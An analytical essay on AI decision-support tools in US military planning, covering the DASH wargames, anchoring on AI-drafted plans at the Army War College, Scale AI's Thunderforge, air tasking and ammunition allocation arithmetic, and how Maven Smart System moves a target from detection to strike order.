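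The company behind the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process. The human participants received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure, and in the rush they often forgot or misremembered parts of it. Most participants knew air operations, but some problems involved other fields, such as a mysterious electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced joint staff might do much better than 48 per cent. But in war, tired junior staff also face unfamiliar problems, and such software may help most in those conditions.

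The Air Force assessed the plans itself. In its public accounts, it does not identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. It also does not give the number of trials or plans, so 97 per cent could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 291 out of 300. There appears to be no scientific paper on the results.

Another weak point was that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay by hand. DASH 3 may therefore have barely tested the kind of mistake that General Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output from the AI. But the team might not have counted it as a hallucination if the AI matched a real weapon to a real target without accounting for cloud.

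First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. That assessment is probably a better guide to the tools than the 97 per cent figure. Ohlund himself considered none of the six ready for operational use, and his team counts drafting a course of action as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

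### Starting from the machine's plan

A draft that is 80 per cent right helps only if the staff find the errors in it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report on two wargames at the US Army War College in July 2025 that give some idea of how this can go wrong. Participants used Donovan, a planning tool from the company Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using the AI tool Donovan. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. They noticed the problem thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it delayed changing the plan.

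They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer given, and they also see automation bias in the remark. The two effects can reinforce each other. A planner who starts from a finished draft can spend half an hour refining it before asking what forces are available, which a planner starting from a blank page has to ask early on.

In the other game, on 1 July, student strategists had to devise an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was much less aggressive than the one Donovan first recommended, so people do not always stay close to the machine's first answer. But neither the students nor Donovan took Taiwan into account, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot raise a consideration that has no precedent in their data. That conclusion is too strong, because the students missed Taiwan too, and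 one omission by one model cannot establish what all such models are unable to do.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that in early 2026 three faculty panels gave the War College's oral examination to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and all four passed without access to the core course materials. The examination measures strategic thinking in conversation, not how receiving a finished plan affects a staff, and better models could make anchoring worse. War on the Rocks warns that more coherent output can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. A newer model might well have remembered the resource limits in the Pacific game, and the team would then have had even less reason to look for whatever else the model had missed.

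### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DOD, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, an AI planning system whose first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The system combines Scale's agents with software from the arms company Anduril and a Microsoft language model, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action".

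Thunderforge also critiques war plans. According to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents examine a plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked. This avoids much of the anchoring problem because the staff write the plan first. Canter wanted this kind of agent for staff work.

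Indo-Pacific Command planned to use the project's tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which the headquarters plays against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). IEEE Spectrum reported that the command tried some of them in a tabletop exercise that June, while the project was at an early stage. By January 2026 Scale had a more ambitious use in mind. Writing for the company in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. The simulations would come before the commander's decision, unlike in COA-GPT's 2024 test. More runs would still not reveal problems caused by conditions the simulation omits, such as cloud.

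The main performance claim for Thunderforge is that teams using it completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output at least as good. *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the finding to an independent research organisation, relaying an item from Breaking Defense that promotes a Scale AI e-book. Most claims in this field lack a control group, but the item does not name the organisation, give the number of teams or explain how quality was judged.

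Scale AI's sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* stretches the finding to "strategic and operational planning time", but mission analysis is only the first part of planning. If it takes 10 of 50 planning hours, cutting it by 36 per cent saves 3.6 hours, or about 7 per cent of the total. In May 2026, DOD awarded Scale a $500 million contract for help with sifting data and making decisions, five times the value of its agreement with the company from the previous September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

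### Chinese planning software

Good public evidence on China is scarce. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of legal risk when language models make military decisions, cites a 2019 source for the claim that China has made AI in military planning a national priority. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese procurement documents present AI-DSS partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. If so, the officers who depend most on the software may struggle to notice its errors. The article describes their headquarters as an inviting target for deception.

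The technical literature offers only fragmentary evidence about Chinese AI planning tools. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) mentions MilChat, an offline assistant that gives military personnel information about enemy equipment. MilChat runs on an adapted version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen, so its use in MilChat does not prove that the Chinese armed forces use the assistant. Looking up equipment is also a much simpler task than writing a campaign plan. No public test comparable to DASH seems to exist for a Chinese AI planner.

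### Options the commander never sees

A commander who receives three AI-generated options can choose one, change it, reject all three or ask for more. The commander also decides how much risk to accept. But it is hard to judge whether the system showed the right three, and the rule used to rank them may have shaped the outcome more than the commander's final choice.

In the earlier example of the enemy column at the river, a program might generate 300 ways to stop the column. It would score each option the way COA-GPT's simulation scored combat, adding ten points for every enemy unit destroyed and subtracting ten for every friendly unit lost. It would then show the commander the top three.

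| Option | Enemy units destroyed | Friendly units lost | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the bridges at dawn | 26 | 1 | 250 | Yes |
| Bomb the bridges at noon | 25 | 1 | 240 | Yes |
| Bomb the bridges at dusk | 24 | 1 | 230 | Yes |
| Ambush the column on the near bank | 30 | 8 | 220 | No |
| Block the approach road with mines | 6 | 0 | 60 | No |

The commander chooses the hour of the attack, but the bridges go on the target list regardless. The mission was only to stop the enemy column from crossing. Blocking the road would also have done that, with no friendly losses and the bridges left intact for the friendly crossing a week later. That option ranked far down because it destroyed few enemy units.

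If the commander had told the program to deduct 200 points for destroying the bridges, the ambush would have come first and the roadblock second. The commander should decide how much the bridges are worth, but here whoever configured the software decided it by leaving them out of the score. The commander needs a say in the scoring before the program ranks the options. Requiring the options to differ, as COA-GPT's instructions do, would also help, provided that someone checks whether they do. Otherwise, three versions of one plan that differ only in departure time might pass as three options.

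A strong reply to this worry is that staffs have always filtered options. War on the Rocks points out that armies created staffs because no commander can absorb all the information behind a decision. Officers drop most ideas in conversation, often before anyone has written them down, and they drop some for bad reasons, such as habit or a superior's known preferences. In General Claude's account of DASH 2, the operators offered only three options, while the software offered ten. Software can also keep every option it rejected, along with the score, which would make its filtering easier to inspect than a staff's.

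Filtering options is not new, and AI filtering could be more open than filtering by staff officers, but it may be harder for a commander to question. An operations officer who dropped the roadblock option can explain why, and another officer may have argued for keeping it. A log of 300 options helps only if someone reads it, and a fast-moving headquarters may have nobody free to do so. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI agents will also help issue the orders once the commander has chosen, saving hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. Subordinates can currently use some of those hours to ask why nobody considered the road.

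A log doesn't help when the software never generated an option, as happened with Taiwan in the War College game. Only someone who has thought about the problem independently can notice the gap, so Wilcox and Metcalf, like Canter, want planners to start without the software. Human staffs also miss things, but two staffs will probably miss different things, whereas Indo-Pacific Command and European Command could miss the same ones if both plan with Thunderforge.

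## How supply and flight schedules decide which targets can be struck

Scheduling is part of targeting because a commander who decides to bomb a bridge still needs bombs, aircraft, crews and fuel in the right places on the right day. If the staff cannot bring them together, the bridge stays on the target list and nobody attacks it.

According to RUSI, people in defence often cite supply work, such as faster delivery of fuel and ammunition, as a primary use of AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine what an AI-DSS could do in supplying US Army artillery with ammunition and in planning each day's air missions. They chose these processes because both need a lot of data, people and coordination, and both are slow enough to delay an operation. Neither of the systems they propose existed when they published in July 2026, although some parts were in development.

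It is harder to say what the US armed forces already use. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report that AI was helping commanders manage supplies from ammunition to spare parts, and that it could instantly work out how a change of target affects aircraft, weapons, crew rosters, flight plans and fuel. The report did not name the software that does this, and the American and Israeli governments declined to explain exactly how they were using AI. Four months later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco listed seven digital tools for air planning from public sources. As far as they could tell, only KRADOS, a cloud-based planning suite, was working with live data in actual air operations centres, and no tool managed the whole cycle. The Air Force therefore probably has software for parts of the job, and it may also have classified tools.

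### Ammunition for the guns

MSS helps Army artillery find and engage targets more quickly, so the guns also use up their ammunition more quickly and the staff have less time to order more. Suppose a battalion holds 600 shells and fires 400 a day, so its stock lasts 36 hours. If a convoy takes 24 hours to arrange and arrive, the staff have 12 hours to order it. If faster targeting raises the rate of fire to 600 a day, the stock lasts only 24 hours and the staff must order at once.

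Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the supply process into four steps and would extend MSS to cover all of them.

1. **Forecast.** The staff estimate how much ammunition the guns will need from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. MSS already contains the targets that are ready or in preparation, so it could generate the forecast from current fire plans.
2. **Stock reports.** Units report the ammunition they hold, how fast they are using it and what they will need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is working on a digital version, LOG TAK. Inside MSS, its figures would appear beside the fire plans and update in near-real time.
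3. **Order.** Logistics staff now check the incoming figures, find out what each supply point has, and write the order by hand. The AI-DSS would keep a draft order up to date as the fire plan and stocks changed, and a commander would decide when to send it. For this, MSS would need the location and readiness of depots, trucks and supply units.
4. **Distribution.** Planners have to find transport and a passable route, and coordinate with the commanders whose areas the convoy will cross. The AI-DSS would combine a live map of routes and threats with scheduling software like that of parcel companies. Parcel companies do not drive off-road or under fire, so Army engineers are developing the route data separately.

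The order and the delivery plan both depend on the stock reports. Suppose the battalion reports 600 shells but has only 450. At 400 a day, its shells will last 27 hours instead of 36. If the staff order more at the twelfth hour, which the reported figure allows, the convoy arrives at hour 36 and the guns have nothing to fire for nine hours. The targets planned for those hours go unattacked unless somebody finds another way. An accurate count would help this battalion more than any of the AI would. Better routing software, for example, would not help, because the convoy would still leave too late.

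### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

For each target in an air strike, planners choose a weapon, an aircraft that can carry it past the air defences, and a crew. They may add escorts, jamming aircraft and a rescue team, and all of these aircraft need tankers to refuel them in flight. One planning cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. The best aircraft for one target is often the best for another, so planners have to go back and try different combinations.

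The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish this air tasking cycle from the broader targeting cycle. The two have similar stages, but the targeting cycle can be longer or shorter depending on the situation, while the air tasking cycle has fixed deadlines. The table shows the deadlines for an order that takes effect at 06:00 on a Friday. The last column gives the views of Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

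| Stage | Hours before execution | In the example | Main product | Expected value of an AI-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Tuesday 06:00–18:00 | Air operations directive, which sets the priorities for the day | Not examined |
| 2. Target development and nomination | 60–36 | Tuesday 18:00–Wednesday 18:00 | Prioritised target list | High |
| 3A. Weaponeering | 48–18, together with 3B | Wednesday 06:00–Thursday 12:00 | Weapons and mission plans for each target | Useful for gathering information, unreliable for the choices themselves |
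| 3B. Allocation | 48–18, together with 3A | Wednesday 06:00–Thursday 12:00 | Master air attack plan, due about 24 hours before execution | High |
| 4. Order production | 18–12 | Thursday 12:00–18:00 | Air tasking order, airspace control order and special instructions | High |
| 5. Execution | 0, then 24 hours of flying | Friday 06:00–Saturday 06:00 | The missions flown | Not examined; other tools exist |
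| 6. Assessment | During and after execution | From Friday 06:00 | Damage assessments and mission reports | Not examined; other tools exist |

Friday's target list closes at 18:00 on Wednesday. If an analyst nominates a bridge at 20:00 that evening, it has to go on Saturday's list, which closes at 18:00 on Thursday, so aircraft assigned through the normal cycle would attack it on Saturday at the earliest. The force keeps a few aircraft on alert for urgent targets, but they cannot attack dozens of targets that a commander suddenly wants struck within a day or two.

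One of the two CSET researchers saw this happen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. General Tommy Franks, the American commander, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days for attacks on targets his staff had already identified. The timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual still uses it.

A new order takes effect every day, so the cycles overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count at least five orders in progress at any time. Aircraft are flying one, staff are assessing the results of another, and planners are preparing three more at successive stages. A delay can therefore affect the next day's work as well.

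*Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 thesis by Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, compares this arrangement to a factory in which each team waits for information from the team before it. It illustrates the problem with a game in which players sit in a line, roll dice and pass on that number of matchsticks, but can't pass on more than they hold. If the first player rolls a two and the second rolls a four, only two matchsticks move on. Headquarters staff can recover some lost time by hurrying, so guidance that arrives 30 minutes late may delay target nominations by only 15 minutes. Even so, the thesis identifies chokepoints that often make the order late or reduce its quality. It assumes a fully staffed headquarters with trained people and working computers, so real delays may well be worse.

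### What the software would and would not do

Staff now build the prioritised target list largely in spreadsheets and slides. Headquarters on separate networks often edit separate copies, so someone may work from an outdated one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose replacing the copies with one system that holds current intelligence on every target and produces slides when needed.

The strongest case for comparing military planning with parcel delivery is allocation, which decides which aircraft and weapons go to which missions and when. FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve a similar problem every day, with parcels in place of weapons, warehouses in place of air bases and addresses in place of targets. The same arithmetic applies, but military targets may move to avoid a strike or fire at the aircraft. Scheduling software can allow for a missile battery near the route only if somebody has found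 the battery and entered it.

The case for automating order production is also good. An air tasking order gives each aircraft its call sign, radio frequencies, target, timing, tanker and the amount of fuel to take on. Writing these orders is tedious, and people make mistakes. The Air Force's existing planning system already generates the order from the master plan, and such rigidly formatted documents may need no new AI. A language model could help with the special instructions, which aircrew read as ordinary text, and with versions for allies that leave out restricted information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco keep the models to narrow tasks like these to limit the risk of invented content.

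They do not expect AI to choose weapons or plan mission tactics reliably, and leave both to experienced people. Squadrons usually promise a set number of flights a day with a general-purpose load of weapons, and headquarters matches these flights to targets. If a target needs something unusual, planners have to contact the squadron and work out the details. The AI-DSS would save them some of these calls by showing which weapons, aircraft and crews are available.

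This doubt seems at odds with other evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe software that already uses data on accuracy and delivery conditions to propose pairings of weapons and aircraft. The department reports that AI tools in DASH 2 did this as accurately as people. Since computers can do the matching, the doubt makes more sense if it concerns conditions missing from the calculation, such as the cloud in General Claude's example. The Joint Chiefs also use weather to illustrate the limits of automation, because an officer who receives weather data directly from another machine may not know that it has expired or that no forecaster has looked at it.

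### How many hours the software could save

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that an AI-DSS would accelerate steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. They get 60 by adding 24 hours for target development, 30 for weaponeering and allocation, and 6 for order production. But weaponeering starts 12 hours before target development ends, so the three stages take 48 hours of elapsed time, from 60 hours before execution to 12 hours before it.

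Even if software did all this work instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours. The first 12 hours go to objectives and guidance, and units need the last 12, between publication of the order and the start of flying, for their own detailed planning.

The likely saving is smaller. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect allocation and its review to take a few hours with software, instead of the current 12 to 18. If it took four, the staff would save 8 to 14 hours. The whole cycle would shrink by that much only if planners also finished choosing weapons sooner, because the software can't schedule a mission until planners have decided what the aircraft will carry. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not propose a new length for the cycle.

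The figure of 12 to 18 hours comes from the thesis by Conner and colleagues, who built their timeline from notional times scattered through a 920-page Air Force publication. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found much the same timings in the 2024 manual. Both the publication and the manual describe how long the work should take, but a headquarters under pressure may need more or less time.

The gain in flexibility could matter more than the gain in speed. If a commander adds a mission after the target list has closed, planners must take aircraft from another mission, find replacements, and rearrange the tankers and escorts for both. They can make these changes by hand only in simple cases. Software could make them quickly and show planners several ways to fit the mission in. This would have suited General Franks, because the staff already knew his targets and only wanted to move them forward.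 For a newly discovered target, someone would first have to choose the weapon.

### A small allocation problem

The basic calculation in allocation is short. Give each possible mission a priority, p, and count the refuelling slots it needs, r. A slot is one turn at a tanker aircraft. Let x be 1 if the mission flies and 0 if it does not. If there are n possible missions and R slots, the software looks for the set of missions that will

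maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

subject to r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ ≤ R.

A real plan needs a similar limit for each type of bomb, aircraft and crew, and must also fit the missions into a timetable. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assigning weapons to targets, describes mixed-integer linear programming, a family of methods that treats such limits as absolute. The program cannot schedule a mission when no slot is available, however high its priority. Simpler assignment methods can only discourage exceeding a limit by adding a penalty to the score. However, the computing time for mixed-integer linear programming grows rapidly with the size of the problem.

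Suppose the staff have four slots and three possible missions. Mission A attacks a command bunker deep in enemy territory, has a priority of 10 and needs three slots. Mission B attacks a bridge and has a priority of 7. Mission C attacks an ammunition depot and has a priority of 5. B and C need two slots each.

| Missions flown | Slots needed | Total priority | Total if A's priority is 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
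| A only | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| B and C | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| A and C | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| A and B | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 22 | 25 |

With four slots, the best plan is to fly B and C, for a total score of 12. This plan leaves out A, the top priority, because A scores only 10 and would leave one slot that neither B nor C could use.

If a planner raises A's priority to 13, A flies alone instead, and the bridge and the depot are not struck that day. If the priorities stay the same but mechanics return a tanker to service, which provides a fifth slot, A and B fly for a combined priority of 17 and only the depot is not struck.

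The commander may not know that the choice between 10 and 13 decides whether the force attacks the bunker or the other two targets. The prioritised target list ranks the bunker first, the bridge second and the depot third. Both sets of numbers respect that order, but the ranking doesn't show how much more the bunker matters than the bridge. Somebody on the staff, or at the company that configures the software, has to turn the ranks into numbers.

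Planners could work strictly down the list without using the numbers, which would mean flying A and leaving one slot empty. That plan is better if the enemy directs its air defences from the bunker and every later mission depends on destroying it. If the three targets are of similar importance, attacking two of them makes better use of the tankers. The commander can mark A beforehand as a mission that must fly, but someone first has to tell the commander that the software might drop it.

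An error in a logistics figure can have the same effect as a change in priority. Suppose mission A needs only two slots, but the planner has used a fuel table for a heavier aircraft and entered three. With the correct figure, A and B would fit into the four slots and score 17. The error replaces the bunker with the depot in the day's attacks. A maintenance record that lists a repaired tanker as broken would also take away a slot. In both cases, the target folders are unchanged, the legal review remains valid, and nobody has a reason to look at the targets again.

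Allocation chooses only among targets that have already passed validation, so a wrong slot count cannot put a hospital on the target list. The error can delay an attack, cancel it, or lead planners to use another weapon. A change of weapon matters most for people living nearby, since a different bomb may cause different damage. The staff would then need a new collateral damage estimate.

The air component commander also reviews and approves the master air attack plan, and would surely notice if the top target were missing from a list of three, but could much more easily overlook the loss of the forty-first target out of 300. The software could help by listing every mission it dropped and the smallest change that would restore it. For the bunker, this would be one more refuelling slot or a priority above 12.

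American doctrine treats trade-offs between targets as a matter of judgement once flying has begun. When a new target appears, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the director of the operations centre to advise whether to attack it instead of a scheduled one, and to consider what happens if the force leaves either alone. An allocation program makes hundreds of these trade-offs at once before takeoff, comparing targets only by the numbers the staff have entered.

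### Data in unit spreadsheets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard data as the main obstacle to both systems. They expect a lot of software work, but point out that companies already run programs of similar size and purpose. Unlike these companies, the armed forces have no up-to-date central record of what they own, where it is and who can operate it. For air planning, such a record would have to cover each aircraft's condition, each crew member's qualifications, the weapons at each base, and the supply of fuel and tankers.

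Units keep much of this information in their own files. Staff at almost every command the two researchers contacted joked that Microsoft Office was their primary weapon system.

In the researchers' example, a target requires four long-range missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. The mission looks possible, but the pilots need a special qualification to use the missile. The squadron keeps those records in its own files, so the software lacks them until someone asks the squadron. Treating the pilots as qualified may cause the plan to collapse a few hours before take-off, while treating them as unqualified may remove a feasible attack from the plan without anyone noticing.

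Units tend to treat such records as local administrative data. The people who own the data worry that outsiders will misuse it or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but want the owners to help design how the software uses the data rather than withhold it. They see Hegseth's order to open up the department's data as the best chance so far to get it shared.

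The department's main defence review promised common data standards in 2006. In the twenty years since, the department has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find relatively little progress on data about ammunition stocks, trucks, spare parts and pilot qualifications, which allocation software would need most.

If the data problem can be solved, they expect fewer copying errors, less manual work, faster planning and easier late changes. They base much of this on the Army's experience with artillery targeting, but also list risks, including too much trust in the software. They note that a headquarters could use the time saved on ammunition planning either to react faster or to review plans more carefully and explore alternatives. The same choice arises in air planning, where they also expect staff numbers to fall.

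## Targeting software from detection to strike order

MSS already gives targeting staff much of the kind of shared record that air and supply planners lack. Staff can use it to find a target, choose a weapon and send the order to fire without changing programs. DOD declines to discuss how commands use MSS in operations, but demonstrations, company documents and soldiers' accounts show how a target moves through it.

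### One target from video to strike order

Suppose the enemy column approaching the river has a mobile air-defence launcher, which parks beside a wood 300 metres from a village. An American drone films it. The steps below mainly follow *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, and a public demonstration in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes the demonstration.

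1. **Data feeds (software).** MSS puts the drone's video on one map with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. **Detection (software).** A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones in Palantir's demonstrations, according to an article on the news aggregator SoylentNews.
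3. **Check of the label (person).** An analyst looks at the image and confirms or rejects the label. CSIS calls this validation, but it is narrower than validation in joint doctrine. The analyst confirms that the object is a launcher, while the doctrinal check asks whether an attack on it would be lawful and fit the commander's guidance.
4. **Nomination (person, then software).** A few mouse clicks turn the detection into a case, and MSS moves it into a workflow. In an artillery brigade described by the Kentucky National Guard, operations staff then check the target against the commander's objective.
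5. **Strike options (software).** An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or rocket launchers that could attack. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. **Approval (person).** The user selects an option, and the request goes to whoever in the chain of command can approve the strike.
7. **Transmission (software).** MSS passes the target data to the firing unit's own system. For Army artillery this is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which generates the fire mission.
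8. **Damage assessment (both).** Sensors keep watching the launcher. Analysts judge the damage and store their assessment in MSS.

The demonstration did not show the legal review, the collateral damage estimate or the check against the no-strike list, although RUSI reports that MSS hosts tools for estimating collateral damage. So a viewer can't tell whether the software would block a strike on the launcher if nobody had assessed the risk to the village. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what MSS does. The official added that it had led people to conclude, wrongly, that AI was running the war with Iran.

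How much a person does after approval depends on how the armed force sets up the software. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that, in trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. A Palantir representative also gave her the example of a message sent over Link 16, a military data network, straight to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot would only have to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The pilot would still be making a decision, but would have little basis for refusing if shown only the coordinates.

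The software that sends orders to weapons is changing too. The US Army reported that in a May 2025 test, the intended successor to its artillery software sent a fire mission to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, whose crew carried it out without firing a rocket. Direct links like this prevent copying errors, but they may also remove a person who would have noticed something odd while typing in the coordinates.

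The analyst's check in step 3 may not cover everything that commanders receive. According to SoylentNews, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) that Maven would start sending commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. He was describing intelligence products, which someone could still check before a strike.

### What language models add

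The yellow box comes from a vision model, which developers train on images to find particular kinds of object. MSS uses language models for work with text. An analyst can ask in plain English which enemy units have moved since yesterday, or ask for a summary of forty reports about a bridge. CSIS describes three such tools, based on Palantir's documents. Maven Threads works on files that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets people who can't write code build functions that run on a language model.

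Language models can also propose courses of action. In 2023, Palantir demonstrated planned features for this with an invented scenario, in which an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several plans and used the same screen to start carrying one out. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said that MSS could search intelligence libraries and draft summaries or potential courses of action.

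Another tool deals with disclosure paperwork. Before American staff give an ally a report on the launcher, they have to check whether policy allows it. MSS tracks disclosure requests, uses a language model to search the policies, and sends releasable products to partner networks. This clerical work affects how soon an allied battery near the river learns about the launcher.

During the Iran campaign, Anthropic's model Claude was mainly used to sift intelligence reports, according to a source familiar with its military use cited in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. Daily use in MSS peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, and officials say the system handles about 6 million pages a day. At one page a minute, 10,000 people would each have to read for ten hours to cover that many pages. Analysts can look up the source of an important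 claim, but they can't check everything the software leaves out.

DOD has since planned to move its classified work off Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic, and it is unclear which models have replaced it in MSS.

The two kinds of model also use each other's output. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which language-model agents analysed objects detected by another company's AI. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, said that language models could take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. This could reveal, for example, that launchers always move the night before an attack, but it could also hide a vision model's error. An analyst who sees an image of a timber lorry in a yellow box, wrongly marked as a launcher, may recognise the lorry. An analyst who reads only a text summary saying that four launchers have moved towards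 the river would have to open all four detections to find the mistake.

An anonymous NGA official claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS took the claim from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and gives no measurements to support it.

### How staff work moved onto the same platform

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower aim of detecting objects in drone video, which analysts had been watching for up to 16 hours a day. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Detection alone saved less time than the developers had hoped, because staff still had to move each result by hand through eight or nine other systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and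 3 per cent analysing it.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters for rapid deployments, developed MSS as a targeting system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series started in 2020 as "just a fires exercise", according to General John Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk (2024). Soldiers used AI to find potential targets, then passed them digitally to a unit that could shoot. Software engineers sat beside the soldiers and revised the system in 90-day cycles.

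Ranking weapons requires data that intelligence analysts do not own, such as where friendly units are and how much fuel they have. This gave other staff sections a reason to put their work into MSS:

- An Army aviation battalion in Iraq began importing flight plans directly from its mission planning software. Staff had previously copied the routes onto the shared map by hand, according to the US Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven*.
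- Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, adopted MSS to follow events in the areas it serves, as reported in Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025).
- European Command built a shared command system on MSS for all its staff directorates, according to Stanley's testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).
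- The Marine Corps replaced its manual process for situation reports, in which units tell headquarters what they are doing and what condition they are in, with an application inside MSS. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, puts the number of Marines using the system at about 5,500 in the month before August.

The Army's staff college also plans to teach MSS in its core course for mid-career officers (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Many of these officers will go on to write plans and estimates rather than select targets. By September 2026, DOD's AI chief was saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

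As a result, a staff product and a strike order can draw on the same database. Suppose a supply sergeant correctly records that a rocket battery near the river has run out of fuel. The battery can't reach its firing position, so the software drops it from the options for attacking the launcher and ranks an aircraft with a larger warhead first. The sergeant has changed the proposed strike, and possibly the danger to the village, without seeing the target or sending anyone a message.

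Public sources do not show how often this happens. MSS restricts what each user sees by role and clearance, and its ranking algorithm does not necessarily use every report stored on the platform. Some office data is also stored elsewhere. In May, Stanley told Congress that financial management and audit would stay on an older platform called Advana, although that may have changed since.

### Twenty people and two thousand

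The best-known figure about MSS comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

The report does not say who measured the performance or whether the measure was targets per hour, minutes per target or something else, and it gives no error rates. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so the staff did not face the full confusion of war or the risk of killing civilians. The two headcounts may also differ in scope. The figure of more than 2,000 people is large for one cell and may include much of the headquarters around it, while the figure of 20 leaves out the engineers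 from at least 21 companies who worked on the software.

The saving could still be very large. If a fair count were 200 people against 2,000, MSS would have cut the staff needed by 90%. CSIS calls the reported figure the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it quotes Probasco's passage and adds no second measurement.

Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed that changes in the weather made a detection algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. A fast targeting cell needs people with enough time and experience to notice when an algorithm becomes less accurate.

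### Target counts from the Iran campaign

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign that began at the end of February 2026, according to Central Command figures in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. These are official counts of what US forces struck, and DOD has not published a list that outsiders could check. Combining them gives a rough pace:

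| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
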